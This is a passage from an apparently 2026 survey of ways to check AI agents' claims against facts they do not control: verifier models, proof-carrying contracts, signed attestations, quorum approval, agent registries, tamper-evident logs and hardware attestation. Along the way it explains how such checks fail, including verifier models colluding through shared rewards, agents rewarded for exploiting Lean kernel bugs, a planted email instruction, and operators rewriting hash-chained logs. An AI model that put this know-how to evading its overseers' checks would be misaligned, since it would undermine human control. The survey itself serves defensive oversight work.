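The agent might also pay the supervisor not to look in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Reading a log takes a verifier model little work, but finding every system that depends on a server may take a lot.

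For models, a training reward could serve as the side payment. If developers score the agent and the verifier together on how many tasks they finish, each approval raises the verifier's score. The developers would then be creating an incentive for the two to collude, much as a company does when its auditor depends on its fees. Two models that take turns checking each other could also end up trading leniency if training rewards both for having their work approved.

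The analogy with Tirole's model has other limits. Two copies of a model may have learned to favour the same outcome, in which case the verifier needs no reward to approve it. Rewards also change a model mainly during training, whereas an inspector can expect to be paid for the next report. And nobody can read G or k from a model's weights, so an operator can't use the inequality to work out how large a reward would be enough. The inequality does support rewarding reproducible findings and keeping the verifier's score separate from the agent's success.

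### What reduces shared errors

A verifier from a different model family may still accept the same false claims as the agent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to determine whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would learn more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made the models. Among Hossain and colleagues' frontier judges, errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40).

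Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and reached a more favourable conclusion. Using a verifier to filter answers helped most when the verifier and the model that wrote the answers came from different families, and least when a model checked itself. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. The two results may be compatible, because Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims that neither had written. A verifier usually has to judge the agent's own argument, which may be more persuasive to a model that reasons in a similar way.

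Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested how well reviewers found 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A weaker model from another company offered no advantage over the original. The same-model review records also lack raw output, and Song discarded one run because its origin was uncertain.

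Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and those of a small open-weight one was only 0.07. But the mixed group's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strongest judges from rival companies, since independent errors help little if the added judge is wrong too often.

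Separate data could mean separate training data or separate evidence about the case, and separate evidence has stronger support. When Gorbett and colleagues fitted their two classifiers on different examples, the error correlation fell by 0.04 for one type and not at all for the other, and the share of false claims that both accepted did not change. But this was a small change to classifiers built on finished models, so it is weak evidence about models trained on different text from the start. Two models that see only the same fortnight of usage figures will both miss the payroll job, whatever they were trained on, while verifiers that could inspect a database or the delivered files caught faults that the agent's report concealed.

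Human spot checks can find errors that models share, because people make somewhat different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors were so correlated that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. By the same measure, human annotators counted for between four and six independent votes, although the answer key was the majority view of such annotators. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

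Checking a modest random sample of the deletions that both models approved can reveal a serious problem. If 5% of those deletions were wrong, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong deletion. If 1% were wrong, the sample would need to be about 300 for the same chance. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and find their shared errors.

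Software can direct some of this human effort. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank claims that both models had accepted by how likely they were to be false. On familiar kinds of data, 31% to 48% of the claims in its top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65 on unfamiliar data, so an operator should still choose part of the sample at random. The operator also needs a random sample to estimate how common the errors are.

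Another of their checks needs no human labels. It asks both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three sets of questions, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and this check exposed 2% to 11%. It can't detect a consistent mistake. If payroll runs on a server every month, two models that accept "the server is unused" and reject "the server is in use" are both wrong, but they pass the check.

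Human reviewers can make the same mistake. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary is no more likely than the verifier to discover the payroll job, and people who approve actions one after another miss most of the dangerous ones. A spot check requires enough time and a way to check the facts independently of the agent. For this server, the reviewer could call the payroll team before the deletion.

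## Can facts the agent does not control take the place of its word?

A call to the payroll team is useful because the agent can't write the answer. Several recent systems apply the same idea by breaking a justification into separate claims and testing each one against something the agent doesn't control, such as a permission record, a signed test result or a mathematical proof. A relying party who could test every claim this way would not need to know whether the agent was honest.

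### Proofs from an untrusted author

The programmer's honesty matters least in proof-carrying code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the whole machine, can use this method to run a stranger's code safely. The kernel publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may access. The programmer attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof against the code before running it. For packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic, the check took 1 to 3 milliseconds. It was needed only once, and the filter then ran without further safety checks.

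The kernel does not need a signature or any reason to trust the programmer. If someone alters the code in transit, the proof will usually no longer be valid for it, and if the proof is still valid, the altered code is also safe.

The programmer supplies the proof that the kernel reads, but this differs from self-attestation, where an agent can simply write a passing value into a "days without use" field. The proof has to be about this particular code. A proof copied from a safe program fails when attached to an unsafe one, and if the checker is sound, no other proof will get the unsafe program accepted.

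The scheme also gives the hard work to the untrusted party, since finding a proof can take a long search but checking it is quick. The compact proofs that *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* proposes for agents' actions have the same advantage, since the receiver can check them without rerunning the agent's computation or seeing all its private data.

### The checker and the statement

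Mathematicians now rely on the same division of labour. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and its kernel checks that each proof follows the rules of logic. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. Three papers were later retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

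A reader of such a proof has to trust the checker rather than the author. In July 2026, two bugs became known that could make Lean's kernel accept a proof of "False". Anything follows from a contradiction, so either bug could be used to make the kernel accept any theorem. Patrick Hulin found one of the bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). That bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

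The bug that Ramana Kumar found did affect comparator. Lean's notes say that nanoda, a separate checker, did not have this bug, but that Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the bug report. Independent checkers make such an attack harder, but training that rewards an agent for accepted proofs would also reward it for finding these bugs.

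Other software underneath a proof can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The test found two bugs, neither covered by the proofs. One was in the C++ code that runs Lean programs. The other could crash the program, and nobody had written a specification that ruled it out.

The formal statement is harder to get right than the checker. A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement means what its readers think. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists failures from work on automatically translating mathematical papers into Lean. The files all compiled, but one was empty, another defined a congruent number, a concept from number theory, as "True", and others left out the theorem or included only one direction of an "if and only if". Each new safeguard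 caught one failure but missed the next.

Human review doesn't remove the problem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 statements that people had written and reviewed. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of them, and 7 original papers that had left out assumptions their theorems needed. Contributors to FormalConjectures, a larger collection, had merged 511 such corrections by October 2026, about one for every seven statements.

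A valid proof of the right statement can also give readers unwarranted confidence in the text published with it. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. But Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose proof published with it. Anyone who wants to reuse a step from the prose has to check that step separately.

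*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's criteria for accepting a machine-checked proof. The formal statement must match a trusted version, the code must build cleanly, the theorem proved must be exactly the intended one, and an independent kernel must accept the proof. Software can do most of this, but somebody has to supply the trusted version. If an operator lets an agent write both the statement and the proof, the check depends on the agent's word again, because the agent can choose a trivially true statement and prove that.

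### Proofs about an agent's actions

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to tool calls. A program called the Airlock sits between the agent and its tools. It holds a contract that the parties have signed and a model of what each tool can do. The agent must attach a proof to every call, but the Airlock, not the agent, determines what the proof must show.

Let s be the recorded state of affairs, and let C(s) mean that s complies with the contract. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that using the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′. The main thing the agent has to prove is

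for every s′: D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

The proof has to show that nothing the tool might do would break the contract. Because the agent sees only part of the state, the proof has to cover every compliant state that would look the same to the agent.

In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It may spend up to €2,000, must send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the agent can't prove that the rating is high enough. Later, the agent receives an email containing an instruction to send the passport to another address. It tries to comply, but the Airlock blocks this too because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock can block both actions without detecting the commission or the planted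 instruction.

This session is an illustration, not an experiment. Ciliberto and colleagues proved in Lean that, under stated assumptions, the contract holds for any agent, including a malicious one. They leave open whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough to do useful work.

One assumption is isolation, meaning the agent has no other way to affect whatever the contract protects. Two more connect the records to the world. Fidelity means the recorded state continues to describe the world correctly, and adequacy means that if a compliant record describes the world correctly, the world is safe.

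Suppose a contract forbids deleting any server that has a scheduled job. If the payroll job is missing from the operator's list of jobs, fidelity fails. If the contract instead mentions only processor use, adequacy fails even when the records are perfect. In both cases, the agent can supply a valid proof and delete the payroll server.

### Comparing an explanation with the server's facts

Few operators have formal models of their tools, but most keep records of users' requests, permissions and policies. Zhu and Wang's system, explanation-bound tool execution, compares an agent's explanation with such records. The agent fills in a form stating the purpose of the request, the tool, the resources and limits involved, the policy rules that apply, the level of risk, its own uncertainty, and any untrusted documents it has been working from. The operator's server then looks up its own value for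 each field it can check.

For quantities, the rule is

amount in the tool call ≤ amount in the explanation ≤ amount permitted

If a user lets an agent export up to 100 records and the agent exports 40, it may declare a limit of 50. It may not declare 30, which understates the action, or 150, which exceeds the permission.

The check has three possible results:

- **Deny** if the explanation contradicts an important fact, such as which resource the call would change, or omits an untrusted document.
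- **Review** if the agent is uncertain or has understated the risk, if the server lacks a fact it needs, or if the tool is high-risk.
- **Allow** if every claim matches and the tool is not high-risk.

The server combines this result with those of its existing access and safety controls and applies the strictest. An action sent for review can't run until someone approves it and the server has rechecked the current facts.

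Zhu and Wang tested the check on 136 scenarios, made from eight tasks in 17 versions each. Ninety-six contained a contradiction that called for denial, 32 had a lesser problem that called for review, and 8 had no problems. The full check gave the specified result every time. Zhu and Wang also tried weaker versions of the check on the 96 scenarios with contradictions.

| What the check required | Contradictions allowed, of 96 |
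|---|---|
| Any written reason | 60 |
| A correctly completed form | 55 |
| A form that matched the tool call | 35 |
| A form that matched all the server's facts | 0 |

Requiring a form instead of free text stopped only five more contradictions. Most of the benefit came from comparing the form with the call and with the server's records.

The perfect score shows only that the software follows its own specification, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the rules that define the right results. The weaker versions also blocked all 12 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, because the banking tools involved always required review. The full check only changed "review" to "deny".

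The results were weaker when four hosted models had to fill in the form themselves, even with the relevant facts in the prompt. They got the specified result in 71 of 96 first attempts, 66 of 96 attempts after feedback, and 19 of 32 attempts to repair a deliberately faulty explanation. Results varied widely by model. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B made no errors on their first attempts. Nemotron 3 Nano accounted for 17 of the 25 first-attempt failures, and the other 8 were calls to DeepSeek V4 Flash that got no response from the provider. Missing responses also explain most of the drop after feedback.

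Repair seems to be the main weakness, since Qwen corrected only two of its eight faulty explanations. Of the 64 first or second attempts that should have led to denial, none led to "allow". The errors therefore added time and review effort but didn't let a forbidden action through, at least on these 12 simple tasks.

In the server example, the operator's records could show whether the user's request covered this server. They could support the claim that the server was "unused" only if the operator already had a reliable record of what each server was for. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their check doesn't create such facts.

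### Signed facts from separate sources

Sometimes the missing fact is in another organisation's system, or in a part of the company that the operator's server doesn't control. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) borrows a solution from human institutions. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source, and nobody monitors the doctor's thoughts. The paper calls the equivalent for agents "institutional attestation".

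Its main example is an agent that wants to release new software to customers.

1. The agent declares this intent to a program called the hub. The hub issues a random identifier for the request and lists the attestations it needs.
2. The agent takes the identifier to three attesting sources: the test server, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each signs its own result together with the identifier and an expiry time.
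3. The agent returns the signed results. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, and refuses the request if any result is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy. The tests must have passed and must cover at least 80% of the code. At least two reviewers must have approved it, with no comments left unresolved, and the scan must have found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.

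If the request passes, the hub either releases the software itself or gives the agent a narrow permit to do so. The agent gathers the results but can't forge them, because it doesn't hold the sources' keys. It can't reuse last week's results either, because they carry a different identifier.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature doesn't make a fact true. If someone breaks into the test server or steals its key, the hub will accept whatever the intruder signs. Even results from an uncompromised test server prove little if the agent wrote the tests. The signed results in the example also don't include a fingerprint of the code, so the declared intent has to specify the version. Otherwise, the agent could have one version tested and release another.

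Facts can also change between the check and the action. A licensing body might revoke a doctor's licence a minute after confirming it. Expiry times limit this risk but don't remove it. For facts that can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a very short expiry or a second check just before the action.

The hub also does not check whether the agent is pursuing the user's real goal, only whether an action meets the conditions. Institutional attestation does not prevent a doctor from writing a formally valid prescription for an illegitimate purpose, or an agent from breaking a harmful plan into steps that are each permissible.

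Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working prototype but reports no measurements of how well it resists attack or how much it slows work down. The design would protect the payroll server if the policy required a signed statement from the company's job scheduler, but if the policy required only AWS usage figures, the deletion would be allowed even though every signature was valid.

### The server deletion before a quorum

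He and Yu apply their Distributed Trust Framework to the deletion of a server. The operator's software, not the agent, turns the proposed command into a five-part record called a Justification Proof.

| Part | For the server deletion |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | TerminateInstance, for one named server |
| Context | Connected systems, traffic, owner, protection labels and current incidents |
| Policy | The rules for destructive actions and protected resources |
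| Risk | May be critical if another system depends on the server |
| Boundary | Deletion of this server only, within five minutes, and only if it has no active traffic |

Separate evaluators have to judge whether the deletion is safe. Despite the name, this isn't a mathematical proof, so the record doesn't logically guarantee that conclusion.

The prototype has seven evaluators. Two check policy, two check dependencies on other systems, one assesses risk, one simulates the effects, and one passes cases to a person. A high-risk action needs four approvals from at least three of these five kinds of evaluator. Too many rejections block the action, as does a single rejection from an evaluator with a veto. If the action isn't blocked but has too few approvals, the system escalates the request.

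An approved request produces a temporary credential for that one action. This limit may be as valuable as the quorum, because the agent never has general permission to delete servers. In the test, an ordinary account could change 450 resources on average, while each approval covered only one.

He and Yu ran 10,000 synthetic requests, of which 7,600 were acceptable and 2,400 unsafe. The system blocked or escalated all the unsafe ones. A simpler check that only compared each request with the policy let 336 of them through. He and Yu attribute these failures to outdated or missing information about the state of the system. They also report that the simpler check refused none of 300 attempts to misuse an approval for a different action, resource or time. Those 300 attempts either make up most of the 336 or were not counted among them.

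The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. In 200 unsafe cases, an evaluator returned a malformed verdict. Any one evaluator acting alone could have let 61 of these cases proceed, but the quorum stopped all 200. Without the temporary credentials, all 300 misused approvals would have gone through.

He and Yu created the 2,400 unsafe requests by injecting five kinds of fault that they had designed the system to handle. A perfect score would put the system's miss rate below about 0.13% with 95% confidence if the requests had been a random sample from real use. The test can show that the software enforces its rules quickly (in 58 milliseconds on average) and that some parts are necessary for stopping particular faults, but not how often real requests go wrong in other ways.

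The monthly payroll job could be one of those other ways. All seven evaluators read the same record, so if the operator's map of dependencies omits payroll, none of them will see it there. He and Yu acknowledge this weakness. The final check for active traffic wouldn't help on the 20th either, because the server would be idle.

### Checking what happened afterwards

The claim that nothing else broke needs evidence from after the deletion. EvidenceNet, which Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) describe in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, collects such evidence for changes to computer networks. Before accepting that a job is finished, a program called the broker tells trusted software to run a fixed list of queries on the network's routers. It records the source, command, output and time of each query. Agents can't create or edit these records,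 and any later configuration change makes them out of date.

The researchers replayed 45 sequences of commands from agents' runs on small test networks. A separate program found that 32 achieved the goal and 13 did not. EvidenceNet reached the same verdict in all 45 cases. A log of the commands could not establish success in any of them. These results are stronger evidence than a score on scenarios with planted faults, because the failures came from the agents' own work and a separate program judged the outcome.

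In another experiment, the researchers supplied 27 sets of records that looked satisfactory but were outdated, substituted or from the wrong router. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet rejected them all. The researchers also planted other defects in 24 sets of records, such as a monitoring summary presented as a router's raw output. Two verifier models accepted all 24 sets, which a short program rejected, though the researchers had written it to find exactly those defects. Where an operator can state a requirement precisely, ordinary code seems a better choice than a model's judgement.

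Zhang and colleagues assume that the routers report their own state truthfully. EvidenceNet also checks only the properties on its list. For the deleted server, a broker could query the payroll system that afternoon and find nothing wrong, because the job wouldn't fail until the end of the month.

### Judgements and motives

Some claims, such as that a hotel suits a family or that a saving is worth the risk of losing a server, can't be checked against any outside record. Ciliberto and colleagues handle these by having the parties appoint an expert in advance, for example a specific model with a specific prompt. The parties then treat the expert's verdict as true for the purposes of the contract. In the travel example, the agent asks for a rating of the hotel that pays the commission and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same 5 because the first answer was recorded.

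This prevents the agent from repeating the question until it gets the answer it wants. But the only fact on record is that the expert gave the hotel a 5. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that somebody could write a hotel's description to win a good rating, and judge models are known to give too much weight to persuasive text. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the code-review system can likewise sign the fact that two people clicked "approve", but not that they read the code. Appointing a judge in advance settles whose opinion counts, which is useful when two companies disagree, but the relying party still has to decide whether that opinion is any good.

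An agent's motives are even harder to check. Zhu and Wang's form requires the agent to say whether an untrusted document influenced it. The server can confirm from its own records that the document was in the agent's context, but it has no record of influence, so it stores the agent's answer and ignores it when deciding. Outside facts can therefore show that an agent had the opportunity to follow a planted instruction, but not that it did.

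An operator can instead limit what an agent could achieve with a bad motive. Suppose an agent with a savings target deletes a company's ten standby servers one at a time. Each server is idle and each deletion meets the conditions, yet the company ends up with no backup. A contract like those Ciliberto and colleagues propose can cover the whole sequence, for instance by requiring at least three standby servers to remain at all times. The eighth deletion would then fail, whatever the agent's reason. But somebody has to think of that rule beforehand, and an agent's motives matter most in situations that no rule covers.

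## What can an operator's own registry and logs prove?

In most of the systems above, outside facts reach the relying party through the operator. The operator's software fetches the usage figures, applies the policy and stores the results. The agent can't alter these records, but the operator usually can, so anyone who accepts them is trusting the company that runs the agent.

An operator's registry records each agent's identity and owner, and whether its registration is current. A log records what the agents did. Being properly registered doesn't prevent an agent from deleting the payroll server, and even a complete log may include agents that nobody registered.

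### The operator's case

An operator can monitor and control its agents more closely than any outsider can. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a control system that their company, Aurite AI, runs in a few private pilots. When an agent starts, the system observes facts the agent can't choose, such as where it is running and under which account, and issues a credential that expires within minutes. The agent must then ask a program called the mediator for permission for each action. The mediator refuses anything the company's policy doesn't permit and writes every decision to a signed, hash-linked ledger. It also checks a kill switch on each request, so an operator who revokes an agent stops its next action.

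The operator also has legal reasons to keep careful records. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, notes that the EU's AI Act has rules on record-keeping, human oversight and deployers' duties for high-risk systems, though these don't cover every agent. A company, unlike an agent, can be fined or sued over its records. But after a costly mistake, the same liability gives the operator a reason to prefer a favourable record to an accurate one.

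The operator sees every action only if every agent goes through the mediator. Anyone in a company who can call a model's programming interface can create an agent, and if that agent uses an employee's credentials, its actions look the same as the employee's in the logs. Oswal and Cadeddu have written software to look for unregistered agents, but nothing in their system runs it yet. They also admit that one of their checking programs reported itself ready for fifty days while checking nothing, because its status depended on the absence of errors and a disconnected checker produces none.

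A relying party in another organisation has a harder problem. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, give the example of an agent that renews a company's cloud service. The provider receives a properly authenticated request but doesn't see the employee's instruction, the limits on the agent, or whether a document the agent read along the way changed its task. The customer can send its log, but the log is the customer's own account, which the provider would have to take on trust. If the customer later says it had already withdrawn the agent's authority, the provider still has to decide whether to honour the order.

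### What a registry checks

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a design for registries that work across companies. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) ties each agent to an internet domain name, such as payments.example.com.

1. The company hosting the agent submits a domain name, a version number, at least one address for contacting the agent, and a request for an identity certificate.
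2. A registration authority checks that the company controls the domain.
3. The authority arranges two certificates. One is the ordinary kind that secures a website. The other comes from a private certificate authority and names this particular version of the agent.
4. The authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public append-only record that lets outsiders detect later changes.
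5. The company publishes records under its domain that point to the log entry.

Renewals, new versions and revocations each add an entry to the log. Another agent can check just the website certificate, or it can also check the domain's signed records and the log. If it can't reach the log, it falls back on the weaker checks and records that it did. Revocation is slower than the operator's own kill switch. The design's target is for a revoked identity certificate to show up within five minutes.

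Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with two problems that the basic registration doesn't solve. In the first, a payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, and an attacker has set up a similar-looking domain with a valid website certificate. Because the attacker controls that domain, it would also pass the authority's check. Optional evidence, such as a certificate issued after a check on the organisation itself, could help distinguish the supplier from the attacker.

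In the second, a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS requires a new registration after every change but relies on the supplier to report it. A monitoring service compares the agent's published records with the log but doesn't inspect the running code. ANS can therefore establish which version a company declared, and when. Courtney and colleagues leave checks on the running software to future work.

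GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents* offers a working ANS registry. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, runs the registry and its transparency log, and its public certificate authority signs website certificates for the agents. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that if one company runs both the registration authority and the log, whoever compromises that company can forge entries with no independent check. Their main remedy is to regularly publish a fingerprint of the whole log on a ledger the company doesn't control. This prevents the company from backdating or quietly removing an entry, but it can still log a false entry under the current date.

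GoDaddy promises "no more uncertainty about who operates an agent or what it actually does", but the protocol does not establish what an agent does. The registry stores a fingerprint of the abilities that the agent's owner declares, and declaring an ability takes no effort. *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the Agent Name Service (ANS) project's own site, makes the narrower claim that ANS establishes identity and that applications still decide what another agent may do. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took on ANS in November 2026 with eleven supporting organisations. A technical steering committee now governs the specification, which is still a draft.

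The public registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lists MCP servers, not agents. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, unlike the rented machine in the payroll example. When the Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched the registry in September 2025, it described the contents as "self-reported information" from the servers' maintainers. Volunteers from several companies run the registry, with backing from Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft.

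According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in the entry's name. It holds descriptions and download locations, not code, and leaves security scanning to others. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam they find, but they don't remove servers just for having security vulnerabilities. Removals may also take time to reach users, because most users are supposed to use other catalogues that copy the registry, perhaps once an hour. Each catalogue's operator decides whether to drop deleted entries.

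Some of those other catalogues check more. Docker (2025) ties every server it builds for its catalogue to a specific version of the source code. SiliconANGLE's *Manifold scores 7,700 MCP servers in Manifest expansion* (2026) describes a security company that rates servers from the official registry on their publishers' provenance and on risks in what they declare. Large cloud companies also offer registries for their customers' internal use. Microsoft's Agent 365, announced in November 2025, lets administrators see and restrict their company's agents. Such a registry can help a company find its own agents, but an outsider who relies on it still has to trust that company.

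### Malicious packages with valid papers

An entry in an ordinary software registry can be correct and still leave out important facts. Many packages now carry a provenance attestation, a signed statement of where and how the package was built. SLSA (2026), the project behind a framework for such statements, describes an attack in May 2026 on TanStack, a family of web development tools. The attackers planted code in a cache that TanStack's release process used. When the process ran, the code read a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The packages' attestations were cryptographically valid and named the correct repository and release workflow.

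In a similar attack on June 1, attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to add malicious code without review. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 compromised packages, whose malicious versions together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. The malicious versions also had valid provenance, because Red Hat's own build system had produced them.

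In both cases, the attestations accurately described where the packages came from, but that did not show the packages were safe. A stricter rule might have stopped the Red Hat packages, since the malicious code sat outside the repositories' normal history and nobody had reviewed it. The same rule would probably have passed the TanStack packages, whose attestations pointed to the right place in the right repository.

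An agent registry could fail in the same way. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that if someone replaces a component of a registered agent with a malicious one, the agent still authenticates correctly, requests only permitted actions, and leaves a faithful log. The component can be a tool's description rather than code. Changing the description can change what a model does with the tool, and ordinary software checks don't cover descriptions. Aurite AI's control system doesn't yet check an agent's components before allowing an action.

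### Rewriting a log of three entries

A log can at least make later changes detectable if its entries form a hash chain:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hᵢ is the fingerprint of entry i. If an agent found the payroll job and deleted the server anyway, the log might look like this, with invented and much shortened fingerprints.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
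|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent requests a list of scheduled jobs | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Result: payroll, monthly | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | Agent deletes the server | b904 | 2fd8 |

After the missed payday, the operator changes entry 2 to "Result: no jobs". The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes e35a, but entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, b904, so anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch.

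The operator can repair the broken link by putting e35a into entry 3, which changes that entry's own fingerprint to 61c7, and then signing entries 2 and 3 again with its key. Every link and signature is then valid, and nothing in the chain shows that entry 2 ever mentioned payroll.

An auditor who had kept the old final fingerprint, 2fd8, would notice that it no longer matches. If the auditor had also kept the operator's signature on it, the operator would have trouble explaining why it had signed two versions of entry 3. An auditor who had kept only 7c1e would notice nothing, because entry 1 hasn't changed. The protection therefore depends on an outsider taking a copy after the entry was written and before the operator wants to change it.

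Oswal and Cadeddu accept that their own ledger has this limit. Customers can export entries and check them with a separate program that doesn't contact the company's systems. The export also has to state whether it covers every entry in its period, and an earlier version of the software got this wrong. Signing each entry before the agent may act causes delays. The system could sign slightly later instead, but altering an entry before it was signed would leave no trace.

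Transparency logs reduce the work outsiders must do to check an operator's records. The log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs and repeats this with the results until one overall fingerprint remains. To prove that a log of n entries contains a particular one, the operator supplies about log₂ n fingerprints, or about 20 for a million entries. An outsider who has kept an earlier overall fingerprint can also demand proof that the operator has only added entries since then. Public logs of website certificates work this way. Publishing one fingerprint for a batch of entries takes less work than publishing one for each, but as Brömme notes, it fixes the time of each entry less precisely. It also gives the operator more time to alter entries before their fingerprint is published.

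### Events that never reached the log

An operator has no need to rewrite an entry it never made. Numbering the entries exposes a deleted one, but an event that bypassed the logging program never received a number. Brömme proposes measuring this gap with a coverage ratio:

C = M / N

Coverage is M/N, where N is the number of events that should be in the log and M is the number of those for which the log holds at least one validated record. Suppose AWS's activity log shows that a company's agents deleted 40 servers in a month, and the operator's log holds validated records for 38 of those deletions. Coverage is 95%, and somebody should look for the other two. If the operator takes N from its own log, coverage is 38/38, or 100%. N has to come from an independent source because otherwise events missing from the operator's log are left out of both N and M.

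Even full coverage includes only events that somebody anticipated. AWS records deletions, but not that the agent opened an internal document about payroll ten minutes earlier. If the operator's logging program missed that, there may be no other record of it.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each participant keep its own log, which would reduce the dependence on any one of them. The user's system records the instruction and any approvals, the agent's side records its actions and what it delegated, and the outside service records the request as it arrived. A shared identifier links these records, and separate entries track how the agent's permissions changed during the work. In Li and Xia's example, the cloud provider could then compare its record of the order with a record of the employee's instruction. The customer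 would still supply the record of the instruction, so only the provider's record would be independent of the customer.

Their design lets the software that hosts an agent also record it, which they acknowledge makes collusion possible. They suggest using an independent recorder or registering the records in a transparency log. The independent recorder is the better remedy for omissions, because a transparency log protects only the records submitted to it.

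### Evidence from hardware

A relying party may also doubt that the operator ran the software it claims. An operator could tell a regulator that it uses an audited model, then swap in a cheaper one or switch off a safety filter. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that the action log would still be well formed and correctly signed, because the software whose integrity is in doubt produces the log.

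Hardware attestation is meant to answer this doubt with evidence from below that software. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published an architecture for it in 2023 called RATS, short for Remote Attestation Procedures. It separates three roles:

- The attester is the machine that produces evidence about its own state.
- The verifier compares that evidence with expected values and issues a result. This is an ordinary program, not a language model.
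- The relying party reads the result and decides what to do.

The hardware's maker vouches for the attester's key, and someone supplies the expected values. These roles are kept separate from the attester because a machine that judged its own evidence would be relying on self-attestation.

Sokolov's experiments use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and a set of registers. Software can't write a chosen value into a register. It can only extend it:

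new value = H(old value, measurement)

As the machine starts, it measures each component and extends a register with the result, so the final value depends on exactly what loaded and in what order. To produce evidence, the chip signs a summary of its registers together with a nonce, a random number from the verifier, creating a signed statement called a quote. The nonce should prove that the quote is new.

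An ordinary quote describes a machine and isn't tied to any particular action. Sokolov adds a hash of the outcome in the agent's action record to the data that the chip signs, so nobody can attach the valid quote to a different outcome. He tested the idea on one workstation with a software emulator in place of the chip.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected state, new quote | Attested |
| Different value in the register standing for the model | Contested |
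| Old quote presented against a new nonce | Expired |
| Altered outcome presented with a valid quote | Rejected |

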